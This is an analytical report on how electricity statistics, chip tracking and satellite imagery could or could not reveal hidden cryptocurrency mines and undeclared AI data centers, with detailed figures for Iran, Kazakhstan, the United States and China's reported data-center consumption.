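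Unregistered mining remained a problem in Iran after most of the country's measurable mining had stopped. Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes on its military and energy sites in February 2026, according to Philpot. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reported that officials were still offering rewards for tips in June. On 2 December parliament approved an article that would make unauthorized miners pay two to four times the cost of the energy they used and lose their equipment, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

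### Legal but uncounted in the United States

American miners faced no ban, but the government still did not know how much electricity they used. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) made two estimates in early 2024. For the first, it took the Cambridge estimate of Bitcoin's worldwide electricity consumption in 2023, 67 to 240 TWh, and assumed that the American share was still 38 percent, as it had been in January 2022. This gave 25 to 91 TWh, or 2.9 to 10.4 GW, equal to 0.6 to 2.3 percent of US electricity consumption.

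For the second, the agency searched trade publications, company accounts, news stories and miners' replies to members of Congress. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists 137 sites found this way. The 101 whose maximum demand the agency could establish added up to 10,275 MW. Assuming that they ran at 80 percent of that:

0.8 × 10.275 GW × 8,760 hours = 72 TWh a year

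This is 8.2 GW, or 1.8 percent of average American demand. The figure leaves out 36 known sites and any the agency had not found, but some of the listed sites may have run well below 80 percent of capacity. The two estimates are compatible mainly because the first covers such a wide range.

Ordinary statistics had not shown this load because they record electricity use by broad groups of customers, and a mine is one of millions of customers. Mines range from a single computer to warehouses with 100,000 machines, and owners can move the machines in containers to wherever power is cheapest. Some mines take electricity directly from a neighboring power station, bypassing the utility's distribution system.

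Data on individual power stations were more revealing. The EIA found that output at five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania rose sharply from 2021, after miners arrived, and that the plants used a growing share of it on site. But the EIA had learned of the mines from press articles and company reports before it looked up the plants. An analyst who started from the generation data would have seen five formerly idle plants generating more electricity, but could not have told that computers were the cause.

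The EIA tried to replace its estimates with a compulsory monthly survey from February to July 2024. The agency halted the survey after several mining companies sued, according to the environmental law group Earthjustice. So although the EIA is one of the world's best-equipped energy statistics agencies and publishes data for nearly every power station in the country, its highest estimate of the mining load was still almost four times its lowest.

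### Size, speed and meters

| Country | Estimated mining load (GW) | Share of average national load | Growth | Who held the meter data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2021 | 1.0–1.2 | about 8% | about 1.15 GW in nine months | National grid operator and local utilities |
| China, January 2022 | 2.3 | about 0.24% | Unknown; many miners probably never stopped | State grid companies |
| Iran, 2021–25 | 1.4–4 (official) | 3.5–10% | Unclear; 2 GW in both 2021 and mid-2025 | State utility and its distributors |
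| United States, 2023 | 2.9–10.4 | 0.6–2.3% | about 3.5 GW during 2021 | Many separate utilities |

Kazakhstan's mining load was probably the smallest of the four, but it was the easiest to see. The country's grid is small, its consumption had been growing slowly and predictably, and the miners arrived within months. If the pools' location data are right, the American mining load grew by about three times as much during 2021, but that increase was only 0.8 percent of the national load. If Kazakhstan's 1,150 MW had arrived over five years, it would have added less than 2 percentage points a year to growth in consumption, which officials might have attributed to a good economy.

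Even with customers' meter records that no foreign analyst would see, the Kazakh and Iranian authorities still had to search for unregistered miners. Those records help only if someone notices that a supposed farm or apartment uses too much electricity. An outsider with only Kazakhstan's annual total could have noticed that growth was unusual, but would have needed the hashrate data to connect it with computing.

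The authorities in Kazakhstan and Iran also wanted to find the miners and had reasons to publicize the problem. A government hiding an AI data center would itself control the meters and publish the statistics, so it could leave the site and its power supply out of the figures. No domestic inspector would be looking for them.

In other respects an AI data center is harder to hide than a mine. Mining machines work independently, can run in basic buildings and lose little if the power fails. The Energy Mag notes that AI servers generally need better networking, more elaborate cooling, a more reliable supply and far more capital. A 1 GW site would use as much electricity as about 31,000 mining farms of the size found in Tehran Province, and spreading it over rented apartments would slow any work that needs the chips to exchange data quickly. The nearest equivalents in mining are two sites at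 a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, which may each need up to 500 MW and could be found without electricity statistics.

Miners also switch off when electricity is expensive or Bitcoin is cheap. An analyst with hourly consumption data could look for a load that follows those prices, or for a drop during an internet outage like the one in Iran. An AI site that runs steadily shows neither pattern, and it looks much like an aluminum smelter in the totals. Researchers also got a total for all mining, hidden or not, from the worldwide hashrate, but there is no corresponding public record of the world's AI computing.

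## What China reports about its data centers' electricity

The Chinese government does publish a monthly figure for much of the electricity that its data centers use. According to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), internet data services used 9.9 TWh in October 2026, 34.7 percent more than a year earlier. The whole country used 870.9 TWh, so the category's share was 1.1 percent. October has 744 hours, so the average power was:

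9,900 GWh / 744 hours = 13.3 GW

For the first ten months of the year the category used 89.2 TWh, up 40.8 percent.

The published growth rates agree with one another. Subtracting October's 9.9 TWh from the ten-month total of 89.2 TWh leaves 79.3 TWh for January to September, a period for which Xinhua reported growth of 41.6 percent. The growth rates imply 2025 figures of 56.0 TWh for the first nine months (79.3 / 1.416) and 7.4 TWh for October (9.9 / 1.347), and 89.2 TWh is 40.8 percent more than their sum, as reported. Average power fell slightly, from 13.6 GW in September to 13.3 GW in October, as expected when cooler weather reduces the need for air conditioning. This consistency is only weak evidence that the figures are honest, because an office that invented them could easily make them add up.

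### Which data centers the category covers

The energy administration's release does not define internet data services, but the name matches class 6450 in the 2017 industrial classification of the National Bureau of Statistics. That class covers big-data processing, cloud storage, cloud computing and similar services based on the internet. A later list from the bureau adds blockchain services. The classification sorts organizations by what they do, not by the equipment they run, so many data centers belong elsewhere:

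| Who runs the computers | Class |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and big-data companies | 6450, internet data services |
| Telephone companies | 631, telecommunications |
| Companies that host other firms' servers | 6550, data processing and storage support |
| Search engines, online games and internet platforms | 642 and 643 |
| Banks | 66 |
| Research institutes | 73 |
| Government departments | 92 |
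| Armed forces | No class |

Outsiders cannot see how each electricity customer is assigned to a class. A company that rents out space for servers belongs in class 6550 by the wording of the standard, but a power company might well count it under 6450. Huawei is both a manufacturer and a cloud company, so the heading its data centers appear under may depend on which subsidiary pays the bill. A military data center has no obvious place in the published table.

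### Totals for all data centers

Chinese sources give much larger totals for data centers of every kind. *广东算力半年用电猛增21%，全国算力耗电年均新增将超千亿度* (Lin, 2026) reports that data centers used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6 percent of national consumption, up 18.1 percent from 2024. That implies about 144 TWh in 2024 (170 / 1.181), close to the 140 TWh in Caixin's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid* (2025).

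The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had already put the total at 150 TWh for 2023 in *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024 年）* (2024). Consumption is unlikely to have fallen in 2024, during a building boom, so the two totals probably come from different methods. The academy divided its 150 TWh among 8.1 million standard racks, the cabinets that hold servers, which gives an average of 2.1 kW per rack. A power company official in Lin's article expects 10,000 new standard racks to add about 25 MW of load, or 2.5 kW each. At that load, nearly every rack in the country would have had to be full and busy to reach the academy's total. The total looks more like an estimate from rack counts than a sum of meter readings, and it may be too high.

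Foreign estimates are mostly lower. The International Energy Agency attributed 25 percent of the world's data center electricity in 2024 to China, according to Reccessary's *How China is managing rising energy demand from data centers*. The agency's world total was about 415 TWh, which puts China's use at about 104 TWh. Caixin also quotes a BloombergNEF analyst's forecast of 400 TWh for 2035, about four times the 2024 level. That implies roughly 100 TWh in 2024, which contradicts the 140 TWh given in the same article.

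Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives a range of about 100 to 200 TWh for the electricity China's data centers used in 2025. It also cites a state newspaper's figure of 200 TWh for 2020. Global estimates vary widely too. Wang, Han and Wei (2026), in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers*, found estimates for 2020 ranging from 196 to 1,200 TWh. The newspaper's figure for China alone was therefore higher than the lowest estimate for the whole world.

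Forecasts differ even more. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, expects computing to use 800 TWh in 2030, or an average draw of 91 GW. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* implies far less, since 60 GW running continuously would use 526 TWh.

### Why the monthly figure is smaller

The internet data services category covers less than half of the 170 TWh. Its annual totals can be estimated from the monthly releases. Consumption was 63.4 TWh from January to October 2025, and two more months at October's rate would bring the year to about 78 TWh. According to a CCTV report carried by the Beijing news site Qianlong, consumption in the first half of 2026 was already close to the total for all of 2024. That half-year figure was about 50 TWh, so the 2024 total was probably between 50 and 55 TWh.

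| TWh | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers | 144 | 170 |
| Internet data services | 50–55 | about 78 |
| Other data centers | 89–94 | about 92 |

Electricity use by all data centers grew by 26 TWh in 2025, and use by internet data services grew by 23 to 28 TWh. So nearly all of the growth appears to have come from cloud and AI companies, while data centers in the other classes used about as much as before. This is plausible because new AI sites are large and mostly belong to cloud companies, and banks and government offices have been moving their work to the cloud. Power companies may also have reclassified some customers.

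Telephone companies account for part of the other 92 TWh. At the end of 2025 they had 938,000 racks for outside customers, according to China Electronics News (中国电子报). At the academy's 2.1 kilowatts per rack, these would use about 17 TWh a year, a little under a fifth of the 92 TWh. The rest would have to be used by the telephone companies' own systems, hosting companies, banks, state bodies and ordinary firms with their own server rooms, and no published breakdown shows how much each uses. If the foreign estimates of about 100 TWh for 2024 are right, the part outside the category was about half as large as the Chinese total implies.

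Local figures from power companies also show faster growth where AI sites are concentrated. In Guangdong, 309 data centers used 5.97 TWh in the first half of 2026, 21 percent more than a year earlier. But those in the city of Shaoguan, the province's designated computing hub, used five times as much as before. CCTV's *从前10个月全社会用电量"增"透视中国经济向稳向新行 数字经济正成为新引擎* (2026) reports that data centers in Gui'an, a hub in the southwest, used 3.37 TWh from January to October, up 41 percent. In the industrial province of Jiangsu, internet data services grew 23 percent in October.

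### Comparing electricity with computing power

China also publishes a figure for the computers themselves. Xinhua reported 2,592 EFLOPS of "smart computing power", meaning the capacity of AI chips, at the end of September 2026. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, or 1,000 petaflops. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, which performs about 1 petaflop when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. With its share of the server around it, an H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts. So:

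2,592 EFLOPS / 0.99 petaflops = 2.6 million chips

2.6 million × 1.3 kilowatts = 3.4 GW

This estimate depends partly on the precision of the calculations that the Chinese figure counts, which Xinhua does not specify. An H100 performs twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers. A glossary from the Beijing city government equates one EFLOPS with 500,000 ordinary server processors but does not specify the precision either. If the national figure counts 8-bit calculations, it is equivalent to only 1.3 million H100s, which would draw 1.7 GW.

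Chinese chips also need more electricity for the same work. The research group Epoch AI estimates AI sites' computing power in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit calculations. Its *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Its *Colossus 2* puts the site in Tennessee at 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Tennessee site needs less electricity per H100-equivalent because it uses newer Nvidia chips.

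Data centers also use electricity for cooling and other overhead. According to Rystad Energy, Chinese rules limit the total consumption of new large data centers to 1.25 times what their computers use. The table applies that ratio to all sites, though older ones may exceed it. The last column covers only the computing power added in the year to September, when the national figure grew by 146 percent, or 1,538 EFLOPS.

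| Numbers counted | Chips as efficient as | Computers alone (GW) | With cooling (GW) | Growth in a year, with cooling (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | H100 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit | H100 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 16-bit | Those at Horinger | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| 8-bit | Those at Horinger | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 16-bit | Those at Colossus 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit | Those at Colossus 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

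Internet data services used an average of 13.6 GW in September. Even under the assumptions that give the highest power use, China's AI chips would account for only about half of that, and the rest would go to the ordinary servers that run online shops, videos and office software. The reported total is therefore compatible with the estimate for AI chips, but many other pairs of figures would have been compatible too.

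The growth figures are a stricter test because they leave out the servers that were already running. Consumption by internet data services rose by 2.56 TWh between September 2025 and September 2026, or 3.6 GW. In five of the six rows, the new chips would need less than this. In the third row, they would need 4.1 GW if every chip ran at full power day and night, but 2.9 GW if they averaged 70 percent of their maximum. Some of the new chips are also at sites outside the category, such as telephone companies' data centers. So the reported growth in electricity could have powered the reported growth in computing, even if all the new chips were as inefficient as Huawei's.

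Reported computing capacity rose by only about 6 percent in the two months after the end of July, when the CCTV report put it at 2,450 EFLOPS. Steady growth of 146 percent a year would have raised it by about 16 percent. The difference may simply be because companies install chips in large batches, but the total could also have jumped earlier because officials began to count sites they had previously missed.

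### Huawei's chips and the Horinger site

Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales provide a check that does not use Chinese electricity statistics. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They rate a 910C at 0.76 H100-equivalents. Counting a 910B as half a 910C, which combines two similar processors, gives:

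907,000 × 0.76 + 600,000 × 0.38 = 917,000 H100-equivalents

At Horinger's efficiency, and with the same allowance for cooling, these chips would draw 2.4 GW, or 18 percent of the reported power use of internet data services.

The sales also suggest that China counts its computing power in 16-bit calculations, so the higher rows of the table are probably the relevant ones. Huawei's chips amount to about 1,800 EFLOPS in 8-bit calculations or 900 in 16-bit ones. If the national figure of 2,592 EFLOPS were an 8-bit count, only about 390,000 H100-equivalents could have come from everyone else, including other Chinese chipmakers and Nvidia, which sold chips to China for years. The whole country would also have had just 18 percent more AI computing power than Colossus 2. This inference is uncertain because Epoch AI's sales figures are estimates too, and some chips may have gone into storage.

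For the Horinger site, Epoch AI started from satellite photographs. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power the computers inside can use. Cottier and Bye found four buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated that the four together could support 286 MW of computers. They left out a northern group of buildings, which have few cooling towers and probably contain no powerful AI chips.

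They identified the running buildings by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored ghost images of the fans, which appear when the blades move as the satellite takes a picture. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. They multiplied those buildings' capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone, and got an estimate of 170 MW. In June 2025, only one building was running, with 42 MW of computers.

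The cooling method seems reasonably accurate. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, power estimates for sites with other evidence of their power were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value, though Epoch AI had used those same sites to help adjust the model. Epoch AI expects a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The number of chips is less certain, because Epoch AI infers their type from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. Its 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

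With cooling, Horinger would use about 0.16 TWh in a month at full power, or 1.6 percent of the electricity reported for internet data services. No published Chinese figure gives the site's consumption, but its estimated computing power can be compared with the official total for Inner Mongolia, which Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) puts at 363 EFLOPS in August 2026. Horinger has about 160 EFLOPS in 8-bit calculations, or 44 percent of that total. Cottier and Bye think that another site in the region, run by the company VNET at Ulanqab, is probably at least as large. The two would then make up nearly 90 percent of the total, although Xinhua describes large data centers going up across Inner Mongolia. In 16-bit calculations they would make up about 44 percent, which is more plausible, but this is only a hint because the estimated number of chips has such a wide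 range.

Researchers cannot yet add up individual data centers to get a national total to compare with the official one. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of its sites are American.

### Is there any sign of falsification?

None of these comparisons suggests that China has falsified its data center figures. The monthly electricity figures agree with one another, the industrial classification can explain the gap between them and the larger totals, and neither the official computing power nor the estimated sales of Huawei chips would require more electricity than China reports. The remaining inconsistencies, such as a higher total for 2023 than for 2024, seem to come from different people counting different things.

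However, the comparisons are too loose to rule out that the electricity reported for internet data services is several gigawatts too low. Most of the figures also come from the Chinese state. The main exception is Epoch AI's chip and satellite estimates, whose errors are unlikely to be related to errors in the electricity statistics.

Officials have more obvious reasons to exaggerate computing capacity than to conceal it. State media present the rapid growth of data services as proof that China's economy is modernizing, and provinces compete to be known as computing hubs. A local government that wanted to impress its superiors could count chips that were on order or switched off. This would make the computing figure too high relative to the electricity figure, but the comparison above could miss a large exaggeration because ordinary servers use so much of the power. The limit on cooling overhead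 also gives data center operators a reason to attribute some of their cooling electricity to the computers, but doing so would not change the metered total.

### What the United States does not measure

The United States has no comparable monthly figure. American data center operators have no standard obligation to report their electricity use, as Maksimov explains in *Information Is Power*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. When a company connects a site to the grid, it tells the utility the most power it will ever need, but not how much it will use over a month or a year. Most large technology companies publish one electricity total for the entire business, so Amazon's total can combine its data centers with its warehouses and grocery stores. Researchers who examined 13 major operators of AI data centers in 2024 found that only Google had disclosed how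 much electricity its AI hardware used, and that only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' use separately.

Analysts therefore have to model the national total. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity and projected a share of between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028, a wide range for a forecast only a few years ahead. The laboratory also counts small server rooms and telephone companies' equipment as data centers, so its percentages are not comparable with the 1.1 percent for China's internet data services.

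The lack of data has become a practical problem for the grid. In Virginia, a voltage disturbance caused 60 data centers to switch to their own generators at once, and the grid operator had to cut power stations' output quickly to avoid wider outages. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation issued its highest level of alert about such loads. The first action it called for was collecting detailed information about them. Maksimov wants Congress to require the EIA to run a compulsory survey of data centers, like the one it tried with cryptocurrency miners and abandoned when they sued.

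Individual American sites are often easier to study than the national total. Local governments publish permits that list a data center's backup generators and sometimes include its blueprints, and Epoch AI relies heavily on these permits. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it found six sources on power consumption, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. For Horinger, it had to rely mainly on photographs of the cooling equipment, Huawei's disclosures and estimates of which chips the company was selling at the time.

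## Could electricity figures reveal an undeclared AI data center?

Several proposals for international AI agreements would use electricity monitoring to look for undeclared computing sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check whether a country is keeping such an agreement. It lists energy monitoring, satellite images, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers among the methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. Spies could obtain grid data, or a rival could measure grid activity with its own devices.

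The analyst would then convert energy into computing. Take an H100, which draws 1.3 kilowatts and performs 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and suppose that training keeps it at 40 percent of that speed:

energy per operation = 1,300 / (0.4 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) = 3.3 × 10⁻¹² joules

energy for 10²⁵ operations = 3.3 × 10¹³ joules, or about 9 GWh

According to Wasil and colleagues, the most powerful AI systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train. If a training run of that size takes 9 GWh, it uses as much electricity as China does in less than half a minute. The amount of computing that a given amount of electricity supports also depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's efficiency estimates, the same electricity supports about 2.5 times as much computing at Colossus 2 as at Huawei's Horinger site. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

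As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's growth with its energy use, relying on a 2017 article by Owyang and Shell. That article reports Rawski's argument that a fall in energy use cast doubt on China's reported growth, but it concludes that accusations of deliberate falsification are "likely misplaced". After Rawski made his argument, the statistics bureau revised its energy figures, which no longer show the fall.

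The discrepancy in the precedent was also much larger, a 30 percent fall in energy intensity, whereas a 1 GW data center uses less than a tenth of 1 percent of China's electricity. Rawski could compare two published series that normally move together, but an analyst looking for a hidden data center has no second series showing how much electricity China would have used without it.

### Later proposals rely less on power

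Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also list power grid analysis among their methods. They calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, a load that surveillance of the grid and of private power plants might detect. But in an appendix replying to Wasil and colleagues, they recommend tracking AI chips instead of looking for data centers.

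Scher and Thiergart's main reason is that developers are learning to train one AI system at several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have as many chips as one site with 100,000, and each would need only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if this cost 30 percent more, a government could afford it. They also note that more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI when they wrote, so a search for data centers would mostly find ones doing other work. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so the chips are easier to track from the start.

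The search gets harder each year as chips become more efficient. If the work chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, computing that needs 130 MW today will need 130 / 1.6³ ≈ 32 MW in three years. This matters most when an agreement sets a fixed limit on computing. A state trying to keep up with the leading companies has to keep adding chips, and the largest sites have grown to nearly 1 GW despite better efficiency.

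In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of checks, none of which uses grid statistics: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The power meters would be inside data centers that inspectors already know about and would help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. To find hidden sites, they put more trust in records of who has held each chip and in the number of people who would have to keep the secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, lists 287 contributors.

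*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before each detection method fails. Five of the eight proposals it reviews include some form of power monitoring. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW day and night. A utility would notice such a customer, but many others look the same in its records, including aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals. The world also has an estimated 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centers of that size, and that estimate is probably too low. At 1 MW, the site resembles a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse, and at 100 kW it is one of millions of commercial customers.

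Enforcing some agreements would mean finding sites even smaller than that. One draft treaty in the review would require monitoring every cluster with at least 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kilowatts, less than the average illegal mining farm in Tehran Province.

Koopmanschap and Barten also note that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, which a rival state is unlikely to give. They still see some value in combining it with satellite images, which may show suspicious cooling equipment at a site with unremarkable electricity use. Power monitoring may also show that a data center that looks like an ordinary warehouse uses far too much electricity to be one.

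### One gigawatt in China's October figures

A hidden site would use little electricity compared with China's monthly totals. A site drawing a constant 1 GW would use 0.744 TWh in October, and 100,000 H100s drawing 130 MW would use 0.097 TWh. The table compares these amounts with the October 2026 totals in Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026).

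| Reported category | Total (TWh) | 1 GW site as a share | 100,000 H100s as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity | 870.9 | 0.085% | 0.011% |
| Industry and construction | 579.0 | 0.13% | 0.017% |
| Services | 171.4 | 0.43% | 0.056% |
| High-tech and equipment manufacturing | 111.1 | 0.67% | 0.087% |
| Internet data services | 9.9 | 7.5% | 1.0% |

The 130 MW figure is for American chips and excludes cooling. With chips as inefficient as those at Horinger, the same computing would take 210 MW before cooling, or 1.6 percent of the electricity reported for internet data services. Even that is close to the smallest change the table can show. The government publishes these totals to the nearest 0.1 TWh, so 100,000 H100s would change the last digit by about one.

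One percent of China's electricity consumption in October is 8.7 TWh, or an average of 11.7 GW, which would run about 9 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten use a worldwide count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could also trace many of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those chips use as much power as H100s, they would draw 1.3 GW, or 0.11 percent of China's consumption.

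Chip records therefore rule out a hidden data center large enough to change the national electricity total by a percentage point. The chip count relies on sales estimates and would miss chips from a secret factory. But a factory that could add millions of chips would be much harder to hide than the data center.

### How well anyone can predict consumption

To spot an extra load, an analyst has to know how much electricity the country would otherwise have used. In July 2026 the China Electricity Council predicted growth of 5 to 6 percent for the year. Growth in the first ten months was only 3.7 percent. Consumption in that period was 8,940 TWh, so a year earlier it was 8,940 / 1.037 = 8,621 TWh. The shortfall so far is:

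lower end: 8,621 × (0.05 − 0.037) = 112 TWh, or 15 GW on average

upper end: 8,621 × (0.06 − 0.037) = 198 TWh, or 27 GW on average

Growth could still pick up in November and December, but an association of power companies, with better data than any foreigner, was wrong by the equivalent of at least 15 large data centers. The likely reasons are ordinary. An official of the association said energy-intensive manufacturers had used less electricity than a year earlier for three months in a row. A foreign analyst who expected 5 percent growth could not have told whether heavy industry was using 15 GW less than expected, or 16 GW less with a hidden 1 GW data center offsetting part of the shortfall.

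A load usually has to be about twice the typical error of a prediction before it stands out. If an analyst can predict China's monthly consumption to within 1 percent, a hidden load would have to reach about 23 GW. To detect 1 GW, the typical error would have to be 0.04 percent. Watching for a year would help if the errors were independent from month to month, because averaging twelve of them divides the typical error by √12. The smallest detectable load would then be:

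2 × 11.7 / √12 = 6.8 GW

In practice it would be larger, since a slump in steelmaking or a mild winter affects several months at once.

Revisions to the statistics can also be far larger than a data center's electricity use. If power stations turn 40 percent of coal's energy into electricity, the coal that the bureau added to its figure for 2013 alone would supply about 125 data centers of 1 GW for a year. Electricity totals have been more stable than coal totals, but the second census reassigned to households about five times the consumption of a 1 GW site.

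### The internet data services line

A 1 GW site would be much easier to see in the figure for internet data services, where it would add 7.5 percent. But that category is growing so fast that it is hard to predict what the figure should be without the site. October's figure was up 34.7 percent from a year earlier, an increase of 2.55 TWh, or an average of 3.4 GW. A hidden 1 GW site would therefore look like three or four months of ordinary growth.

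The pace of growth also varies. If October's growth had matched the 41.6 percent of the first nine months, consumption that month would have been 0.5 TWh higher, an average of 0.7 GW. State media did not remark on this change, though it was nearly as large as the load of a 1 GW site. Opening an undeclared site of that size might cause a sudden jump in consumption, but legitimate sites also open suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that a single building at Horinger added 83 MW of computers when it began running in August 2026.

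To find an undeclared site by subtracting the known ones, an analyst would need a nearly complete list of China's cloud and AI data centers with their monthly consumption, and no such list is public. The category also leaves out more than half of the electricity data centers use, so a new site could raise the total for services or industry without changing the category's figure.

### Provinces and small countries

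The same load is easier to see in a smaller total. A 1 GW site would have used 4.3 TWh in the first half of 2026, which is 73 percent of what Guangdong's 309 reported data centers used together. From January to October, it would have used more than twice as much as Gui'an's reported data centers. If a province published such figures honestly, an undeclared site of this size would be easy to notice in them.

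A provincial total for all uses is less informative. In a province that uses 200 TWh a year, a 1 GW site would add 4.4 percent. An analyst would probably notice, but a new aluminum smelter making 650,000 tons a year would add the same amount, at about 13.5 megawatt-hours per ton. Both run day and night, so even hourly figures for the province would not distinguish them. The analyst would need to check the province's known factories, their output and any recent openings. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would add only 0.6 percent, which a hot summer could easily hide.

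In a country that uses 20 TWh a year, about as much as Iceland, a 1 GW site would raise consumption by 44 percent, and a site with 100,000 H100s would raise it by nearly 6 percent. Kazakhstan noticed cryptocurrency miners when they added about 8 percent to its consumption. But small countries are the least likely to build such a site in secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt, close to Iceland's annual GDP. The country would also have to buy nearly all the equipment abroad, so suppliers would know. A larger state might place a site in a friendly small country, where electricity figures could expose it, but a state with enough power at home would have little reason to do so.

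### When the state controls the figures

These calculations all assume that the government includes the site's electricity in its statistics. A government hiding a data center can record that electricity under another industry, or keep the site off the public grid and omit its consumption. Satellite estimates of power station output are much too coarse to reveal a missing gigawatt.

Published statistics could therefore expose a site only if the government hid the building but reported its electricity use. This could happen because different offices handle military secrets and electricity metering, and a statistician unaware of the site might record its consumption correctly. China's coal statistics misled its own planners for years, which suggests that its agencies do not always share what they know. An unexplained jump in one province's electricity use, in an unexpected category, might be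 a useful lead. But once a rival government announced that it had found a site this way, other states would stop reporting their hidden sites' consumption.

A government can also withdraw a series. Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine led to heavy sanctions, and the government stopped releasing monthly oil production figures in 2023. China's statistics bureau suspended its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3 percent. When publication resumed in January 2024, the new rate excluded students and was much lower.

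Outsiders could partly replace the Russian figures because trading partners keep their own customs records and analysts can track oil tankers. But nobody outside China has an independent record of how much electricity each Chinese industry uses. If the government stopped publishing electricity use for internet data services, rivals would lose their most useful figure. They might treat the withdrawal as a warning, but it would be weak evidence of hidden construction, because the Russian and Chinese cases had obvious unrelated motives, such as sanctions and embarrassment.

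### Night lights

The government can't control a foreign satellite's record of night lights, but that record is almost no help in estimating a data center's power use. In a town, much of the evening's electricity goes to lamps, shops and homes, so brighter light usually means more activity. A data center turns its electricity into heat, which its cooling equipment releases at temperatures far too low to give off light that DMSP or VIIRS can detect.

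At a data center, these satellites can detect the lighting of parking lots, fences and entrances. They detected the eight lamps in the wilderness experiment, which used less than a hundred-thousandth of the power of a 1 GW site. A warehouse that uses 1 MW could have the same outdoor lighting as a data center that uses a thousand times as much power. A floodlit construction site may even be brighter than the finished data center. New light in an empty area could give an analyst a reason to order a detailed photograph, but the light could also come from a new mine or a highway junction.

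### Looking for the building instead

Detailed photographs of cooling equipment are more promising. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, roughly a third of a soccer field. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, such a building usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which are uncommon on buildings that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. The cooling equipment of a 1 MW data center looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW data center fits into a shipping container.

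The best evidence for where this method fails comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They caution that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The test did not involve deliberate concealment. If a state hid its data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

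Searching a whole country could also produce many false leads. If such a program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 of them. The images are also expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists prices starting at about $15 per square kilometer. China covers 9.6 million square kilometers, so photographing all of it once would cost at least $144 million at that price. A government with its own satellites would not pay this, but its analysts would still have to look through the images. An unexplained rise in one province's electricity use could considerably reduce the area to search.

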